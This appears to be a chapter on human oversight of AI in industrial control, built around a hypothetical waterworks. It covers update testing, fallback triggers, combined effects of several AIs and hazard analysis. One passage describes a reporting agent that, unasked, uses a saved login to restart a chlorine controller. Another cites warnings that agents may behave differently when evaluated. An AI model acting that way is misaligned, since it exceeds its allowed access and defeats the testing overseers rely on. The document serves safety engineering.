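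A separate draft standard on supply chains, CIP-013-4, may help a little. It would require utilities to reassess the risks of vendors' products periodically after installation, or when an event suggests that the risks have changed (Johnson, 2026, *2025-06 Project Update*). NERC has to finish it by 21 May 2027. A periodic reassessment might reveal that a vendor updates its model without warning, but it could come months after a harmful update. These are security standards and don't cover whether an AI gives good advice, so the owner has to test that separately.

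### Fixed versions, notice and repeat tests

| Remedy | What it prevents or detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version: the vendor can't replace the model without the owner's consent | Prevents surprise updates | The plant still changes, and the vendor may stop supporting the old model |
| Notice clause: the contract requires a warning before each change | Gives the owner time to test | The vendor may forget, or may consider the change too small to mention |
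| Repeat tests: the AI answers the same set of cases before each update and at regular intervals | Detect changes in behaviour, including ones nobody announced | The cases may not include the situation in which the new version fails |

A fixed version gives the owner the strongest control, especially if the model runs on the owner's computer. For a hosted service, the owner should check what the vendor means by "fixed", because the vendor may keep the same model but change the prompt or the software that prepares the data. However, an owner who keeps the same version for years misses corrections and security patches.

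CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that AI vendors disclose any sign that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such disclosure is useful but covers only problems the vendor knows about. An update that the vendor considers an improvement could still be wrong for a particular plant, so the notice clause should cover every change to the model, its prompts and its data processing.

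Repeat tests are the only one of the three that can catch an unannounced change, and they catch more when they include more cases. Suppose an update makes the AI's suggestions unsafe in 1% of situations. A test of 200 randomly chosen situations would have about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of missing the problem. With 500 situations, the chance falls to under 1%. Engineers should also test start-ups, sensor failures and flows close to the limits, because random cases rarely include them. If the AI is an LLM, they should run each case several times, because its answers may vary.

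The remedies work best together. The owner stays on a fixed version of the model, receives notice of a new one, tests it away from the live plant and keeps the old one available in case the new one causes trouble. For the setpoint variant of the waterworks, a range check with safe limits matters more than any of these remedies, because it works whichever model is installed.

### When to reduce authority first

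A review before a change is no help when staff discover the change afterwards. In that case they should reduce the AI's authority first and investigate later. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. These are suggested triggers for the setpoint variant:

| What staff notice | What they do immediately |
|---|---|
| The model's version or its answers to the test cases have changed without notice | Switch to the conventional controller at a fixed 1.0 mg/L |
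| The second analyser or the outlet valve is out of service | Switch to the conventional controller until it works again |
| The AI has access that nobody can explain | Disconnect the AI, then trace the access |
| The vendor reports a fault that could affect the dose | Switch to the conventional controller until engineers have tested a correction |
| Rejected setpoints or low readings become more frequent | Narrow the AI's range while engineers look for the cause |

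The fixed 1.0 mg/L is for normal flow, and a higher flow may need a higher setpoint.

As with any override, the operator on shift should be able to make these reductions without permission, but restoring the AI's authority should require a review. Moving from setpoint control to advice counts as a reduction only if the range check also covers the values that operators enter.

### Lowering the waterworks' chlorine floor

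Suppose a manager at the waterworks wants to save chemicals and asks an engineer to lower the AI's setpoint floor from 0.8 to 0.4 mg/L. At normal flow, that could save up to 400 grams of chlorine an hour, or about 3,500 kilograms a year, worth about $10,500 at the invented price of $3 a kilogram. The engineer can make the change in a minute without altering the model.

| | Floor of 0.8 mg/L | Floor of 0.4 mg/L |
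|---|---|---|
| Lowest concentration × minutes at normal flow | 24 | 12 |
| Highest flow at which the floor is safe, with accurate sensors | 1,600 m³ an hour | 800 m³ an hour |
| Time from the AI's worst setpoint to harm, at normal flow | No harm within the range | 30 minutes |
| Type of authority | Supervisory, with safe limits | Supervisory without safe limits |

The AI can now choose 0.4 mg/L, which gives 0.4 × 30 = 12 and leaves the water short of the required 15. The range check accepts this setpoint, the controller holds it, and every sensor reads correctly. Repeating the model's tests reveals no problem, because the model hasn't changed. The number of rejected setpoints may even fall, because the range is wider. The safety assessment may still correctly state that a range check limits the AI, but this no longer means that the water is safe.

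The separate device that closes the tank's outlet should still catch the error, because its threshold is 0.5 mg/L. But an AI that saves chlorine by staying at its floor would repeatedly trigger the device, cutting off the town's supply each time. Staff under pressure to keep the water running might then ask to lower the threshold to 0.4 mg/L, which would remove the last protection against this error. That request needs its own review by someone who knows why the outlet keeps closing.

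A management-of-change review would stop the original request at its second consideration, the effect on safety, which takes only one multiplication to check. The reviewers could offer the manager a smaller saving instead. If the flow drops to 600 cubic metres an hour at night, the lowest safe concentration is 600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.3 mg/L. The floor could then be 0.6 mg/L during those hours, including the usual allowance of 0.3 mg/L for analyser error, provided the controller raises the dose before it lets the flow increase in the morning.

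## Where oversight by placement gives the wrong answer

Reviewing an oversight decision after every change can't correct a method that was wrong from the start. Grading oversight by authority assumes that the owner can find out what an AI is able to change, and that an AI with less authority needs less supervision. Each assumption sometimes fails. A more careful authority record solves the problem in some cases, but in others the owner needs a different method.

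### A cloud service that writes to the controller

The quickest way to grade an AI for oversight is by its Purdue level, which is often already on a network diagram. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) places agents and LLMs mostly on the business networks, far from the physical equipment. An owner in a hurry might conclude that any AI on those networks needs only light oversight.

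Suppose the waterworks subscribes to a cloud service that forecasts water demand. The network diagram shows the service at Purdue level 5. The vendor has also set up a remote login through which the service writes chlorine setpoints, so it has supervisory authority. The controller's range check would stop it from underdosing the town, but only if the check applies to that login, and the Purdue level doesn't show whether it does.

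CISA warns that AI can open new attack paths from the internet, and that an owner may not know about a product's external connections if the vendor isn't open about them. Network diagrams can also be wrong. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been connected to the internet, and nothing separated them from the rest of the network.

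The owner should grade the AI by what it can reach, as the authority record does. Placement is still useful where something enforces it, such as a one-way link out of the plant, which engineers can test much more easily than a model. An owner with a hundred AI products can also use placement to decide which to examine first, but shouldn't relax oversight of a product until someone has checked its connections.

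### The maintenance AI and the reactor

Some AI systems have no connection to dangerous equipment and still make accidents more likely. Lee and White give the clearest example, from a nuclear power plant. The reactor's heat makes steam, which drives a turbine that generates electricity. The owner installs an AI that analyses the turbine's maintenance records and decides whether staff can do some maintenance tasks less often.

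The trouble develops in steps:

1. Staff follow the AI's advice and do less maintenance.
2. The turbine starts to trip, or shut itself down, more often without good reason.
3. Some of these trips lead to a reactor trip, because the turbine is no longer using the reactor's steam.
4. Each reactor trip places a demand on the reactor's safety systems, which nuclear engineers try not to stress unnecessarily.

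Lee and White discuss this AI among systems whose failure has little or no direct effect on safety, but they warn that existing engineering practices may not highlight the indirect effect.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the turbine trips once every two years, and half of its trips also shut down the reactor. The reactor's protection then has to respond once every four years. If reduced maintenance raises the turbine's trips to two a year, the protection has to respond once a year. If it fails one time in 10,000, the average time between failures falls from 40,000 years to 10,000. The danger from turbine trips is four times greater, although the AI has never sent a command to any equipment. Staff would also struggle to connect a trip in March with an inspection they skipped the previous summer.

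An ordinary business case can easily leave this out. CISA gives a fictional assessment of an AI that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. The assessment requires reliable detection of failures, but it doesn't cover the consequences of late maintenance or what else depends on the generator. One of its measures of success is a 15% cut in maintenance costs, which an AI could achieve by recommending the same kind of reductions as in the turbine example.

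An AI can also matter because people depend on it. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, asks what would happen to a plant if an AI application or its data became unavailable overnight after a fall in the AI market. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial networks. If operators at the waterworks had relied on an AI's suggestions for five years, losing them could affect the water even though the AI never had authority over the water.

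A good authority record would cover the turbine AI, since such a record includes indirect routes such as maintenance timing. The owner would then judge severity by the worst consequence and choose the stricter duties for advisory systems. But this works only if someone traces the consequences far enough, and a turbine engineer might stop at lost electricity sales. A practical rule is to keep tracing until the AI's output can no longer affect how often a protective device has to act or how likely the device is to work. That still requires people from different departments to talk to each other, which a form can't guarantee.

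### Three AIs that each pass review

Reviewing AIs one at a time has the same weakness as reviewing changes one at a time. Suppose the waterworks has three modest systems:

- A planning AI raises the flow from 1,000 to 1,250 cubic metres an hour, which cuts the contact time from 30 minutes to 24.
- A dosing AI lowers the setpoint from 1.0 to 0.8 mg/L.
- A maintenance AI postpones the cleaning of the chlorine analyser, which begins to read 0.2 mg/L too high.

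| AIs that have acted | Chlorine in the water (mg/L) | Contact time (minutes) | Concentration × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1.0 | 24 | 24 |
| Dosing | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| Maintenance | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| Planning and dosing | 0.8 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Planning and maintenance | 0.8 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Dosing and maintenance | 0.6 | 30 | 18 |
| All three | 0.6 | 24 | 14.4 |

The water needs at least 15. A reviewer who checked each AI, and even every pair, would approve all three. The second analyser wouldn't set off an alarm, because the plant allows a gap of up to 0.2 mg/L. Barrett and colleagues point out more generally that a control system with AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended.

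Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because three AIs have seven possible combinations and ten have 1,023. Limits on the water itself scale much better. The floor that rises with the flow would be 1,250 ÷ 2,000 + 0.3 = 0.925 mg/L, including the allowance for analyser error. It would reject the setpoint of 0.8 mg/L whichever AI had raised the flow.

AIs can also work against each other. Suppose one AI raises the flow whenever the town's reservoir is low, and another lowers it whenever the contact time is short. Each keeps reversing the other's changes, so the pumps speed up and slow down all day. Each AI's log looks sensible on its own. The owner can prevent this by giving one controller the final say over each physical variable and letting the other systems send it requests.

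Trust between systems causes a different problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first. Agents may also accept another agent's invented output as fact. At the waterworks, a dosing AI might treat the planning AI's flow forecast as a measurement, when it should read the flow meter instead.

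The hardest case to manage is a fault shared by several plants. Lee and White note that AI systems installed at multiple reactor sites could fail from a common cause. Suppose 20 towns use the same dosing model, and an update makes it underdose in cold weather. The neighbouring waterworks that would normally supply emergency water may then have the same fault. Each owner has assessed the harm to its own town but not the harm of all 20 losing their supply. An owner can ask the vendor to stagger its updates, but a regulator is better able to see the whole problem.

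Sharma and Pursiainen add that infrastructures depend on each other, so a failure in electricity or communications can quickly spread to others. This weakens any judgement of severity that considers only effects inside the plant.

### Agents with general tools

An authority record lists an AI's outputs. This suits a model that produces one setpoint, but not an LLM agent that can run scripts, open files and use other software.

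Suppose the waterworks asks an agent to write a weekly report on water quality. The record lists one output, a document for the manager. The agent runs on an engineer's computer, which has a saved login for the chlorine controller. One week some readings are missing, so the agent, without being asked, uses the login to restart the controller and recover them.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a small error into a serious one. They may also start secondary tasks or create further agents without operators noticing. It adds that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so good test results do not prove how they will behave in service. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which agents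 navigated industrial systems that were new to them.

It is less clear how much authority agents have in working plants. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, write that most industrial deployments are still in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor conditions and people make decisions. An agent might notice that a machine's failures correlate with the number of times it has run rather than its age, and recommend a new maintenance schedule. Krans and Idzikowski expect agents that rewrite control logic in real time to come much later. Lee describes faster adoption, in which AI is entering the control loop and some companies are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

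These accounts may both be right, since exploring a technology is different from running a plant with it. Neither gives a count of installations. Krans and Idzikowski work for a company that builds control systems, and Lee's company sells monitoring, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. They also observe that engineers and operators are already trying AI tools on their own, often without clear rules. That is more useful to an owner, because an agent that nobody has reported won't have an authority record.

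For agents, what the record says they can technically reach therefore matters more than the outputs it lists. The waterworks could move its reporting agent to a computer that receives copies of the readings and has no route back to the plant. Here, enforced placement works better than a list of permitted tasks, because the agent can't use a connection that doesn't exist. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping an approved list of tools and limiting agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or systems.

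This reply is much weaker for an agent that has to act inside the control network. Such an agent is useful partly because it can find solutions nobody wrote down, so engineers can't list in advance every way it might act. The owner should assume the agent can send any command the equipment will accept, and rely on limits outside the agent.

### One ladder for many tasks

Some engineers reject ranking systems by how much they do without people. The best-known official criticism is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board's task force on unmanned military systems reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them unhelpful for design, and even counterproductive.

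The Defense Science Board task force objected that levels of autonomy focus attention on the computer instead of on how it works with its operator, and that they wrongly imply a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission. An unmanned aircraft might take off automatically and follow a planned route, then need close human attention over its target. The task force proposed replacing the levels with a framework for examining who does which kind of thinking, how this changes during the mission, and what trade-offs the design involves. It also thought the military was making too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic landing, so it wasn't arguing for more caution.

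In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) say that autonomy combines at least two things: self-sufficiency, which is a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their operators allowed, because a mistake would have been so expensive. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than it can handle.

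These two dimensions are close to capability and authority, which supports treating capability and authority separately. But Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to balance the two, so authority alone isn't enough to judge whether an arrangement is sensible. A waterworks that restricts an excellent AI as tightly as a poor one may be giving up some benefit, though its owner may still accept that loss if nobody can measure the AI's reliability in rare conditions.

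They also point out that levels don't always have a clear order. At the waterworks, the setpoint variant has more autonomy than the advice variant but can be safer. The arrangement can also differ by function. The same AI might choose setpoints during normal running, hand over to the conventional controller while staff clean the sensor, and rank alarms all day, so calling the whole system "supervisory" would hide two of these arrangements.

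Levels have a reasonable defence. The board was writing about the design of military vehicles, and it mainly objected to using levels as a plan for development. In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, it says that people often misinterpret Sheridan's levels, which had served to describe what was happening in a system. A rough description can help a regulator decide which of 200 applications to read first. Later versions, such as those of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and of Sharma and Pursiainen, are also more flexible because they don't require a whole system to have one level.

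An owner can keep the labels if each one applies to a single output in a single operating mode. The waterworks AI would then have separate labels for its setpoints and its alarm rankings. This takes longer, but it removes most of the problem.

The labels shouldn't become targets. An article in Technology and Society criticises the widely used levels for self-driving vehicles as a poor roadmap because they point in one direction without establishing that the end point is desirable. A plant that keeps its AI at the advice stage for good reasons isn't behind one that has moved to direct control.

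### The reward for calling a system advisory

Any graded scheme gives people a reason to aim for the grade with the fewest requirements. Lee and White say that owners may have more flexibility with an AI that only assists people and whose failure matters little. A vendor can sell such a product faster, and a project manager can avoid months of analysis. Lee adds that pressure from boards, executives and investors to adopt AI is shortening the time for testing and reducing scrutiny of new vendors.

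Suppose a vendor offers the waterworks an "advisory" dosing AI and says in its brochure that the operator stays in control. The AI shows each suggested setpoint on the operator's screen and applies it after 60 seconds unless the operator objects. This is supervisory control with a chance to object, because the setpoint changes even if the operator is out of the room and has approved nothing.

The owner can test whether a product is falsely labeled "advisory". Engineers connect the AI to a simulator, leave the operator's screen unattended for an hour and watch the process. If the AI changes anything, it isn't advisory. Even if the product passes, operators might still accept everything it recommends, so the owner also needs to measure how many planted errors they catch. As with raising authority, the decision should be made by someone who doesn't benefit from it. Krans and Idzikowski say companies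 must settle who owns the boundary between recommendation and action before agents gain more authority.

The oversight duties suggested earlier also reduce the money saved by calling an AI advisory, because they require a conventional check for severe hazards even when the AI only advises. Some incentive to use the label will remain as long as the grades differ in cost. Applying the strictest duties to every AI would remove that incentive, but it would waste effort on harmless systems and might encourage staff to hide them.

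### Whether graded oversight prevents accidents

No published study appears to compare accident rates at plants that match AI oversight to the system's authority with rates at plants that don't. Individual safeguards have better support, since Xia's independent voltage readings and Malik's check on power-grid commands both reduced failures in simulation. But neither experiment tested whether owners choose better safeguards when they start by considering the system's authority.

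Such a comparison would be difficult because severe accidents are rare. Suppose 1,000 waterworks use graded oversight and 1,000 similar ones don't, and that graded oversight halves the rate of severe accidents from one in 1,000 plant-years to one in 2,000. After ten years, we would expect about ten accidents in the group without it and five in the group with it. But even if graded oversight had no effect, 15 accidents would split at least that favourably to it by chance about 15% of the time.

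Poor records make the problem worse. Lee says too many organisations can't work out what happened after an industrial incident, because they have little or no monitoring of their control networks. An organisation that doesn't know whether the AI, a sensor or an operator caused an accident can't tell whether better oversight of the AI would have prevented it.

Lee does give one outcome figure. According to Dragos, industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. This concerns monitoring and cyberattacks, not graded oversight and accidents. Organisations that pay for thorough monitoring may also be better prepared in other ways, and Dragos benefits from the result.

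The case for graded oversight therefore rests on engineering reasoning. That reasoning is enough to justify cheap measures, such as removing write access that an AI doesn't need. For expensive measures, the owner should look for evidence from the plant, such as how often the protection system acts before and after the AI is installed.

### Starting from the hazard

In the main alternative, engineers choose a hazard, ask what could cause it, and only then ask whether an AI could contribute. STPA is one way to do this.

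At the waterworks, one hazard is water that leaves the tank with a product of concentration and contact time below 15. A low concentration could result from a low setpoint, a blocked pump, weak chlorine solution or an analyser that reads too high. A short contact time could result from a high flow or a partly drained tank. The engineers look for any system that affects these causes. They quickly reach the planning and maintenance AIs, which might have seemed minor in a list of AI products. They also find the weak chlorine solution, which is dangerous with or without AI.

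An engineer working backwards from a reactor trip would similarly reach the turbine, its maintenance and the AI that reduced that maintenance. The method suits causes that act together because it collects everything that contributes to one hazard. Barrett and colleagues argue that older hazard analysis worked best when engineers could trace a failure to a broken part and the system didn't learn or adapt. They prefer STPA because AI often doesn't meet those conditions.

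Hazard analysis takes time and can miss a danger that nobody thought to list. Suppose an AI has unexplained write access to a valve that doesn't appear in any hazard study. An engineer who starts by reviewing the AI's authority will find the access and remove it, even without knowing what harm it could do.

| Situation | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has dozens of AI products, most of them probably harmless | Authority | Engineers can check logins and connections faster than they can study every hazard |
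| Someone has changed an AI's permissions | Authority | A comparison with the old record shows the difference at once |
| Several systems can affect the same severe hazard | Hazard | The analysis includes combinations and causes that don't involve AI |
| An AI influences maintenance, planning or alarms | Hazard | The search reaches systems that have no connection to the equipment |
| An agent with general tools works inside the control network | Both | Engineers first limit its reach, then study what it could still do |

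The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both approaches, raising agents' autonomy in stages and using STPA. It recommends STPA because it considers analysing components separately insufficient for systems whose risks often come from interactions.

The order depends on the owner's situation. The waterworks has only two main hazards, so its engineers can sensibly begin with those. A refinery usually has hazard studies already, and its engineers can add AI to the causes those studies list. A company that has just discovered 60 AI products across ten sites should begin with authority, because it urgently needs to know which products can change anything in a plant.
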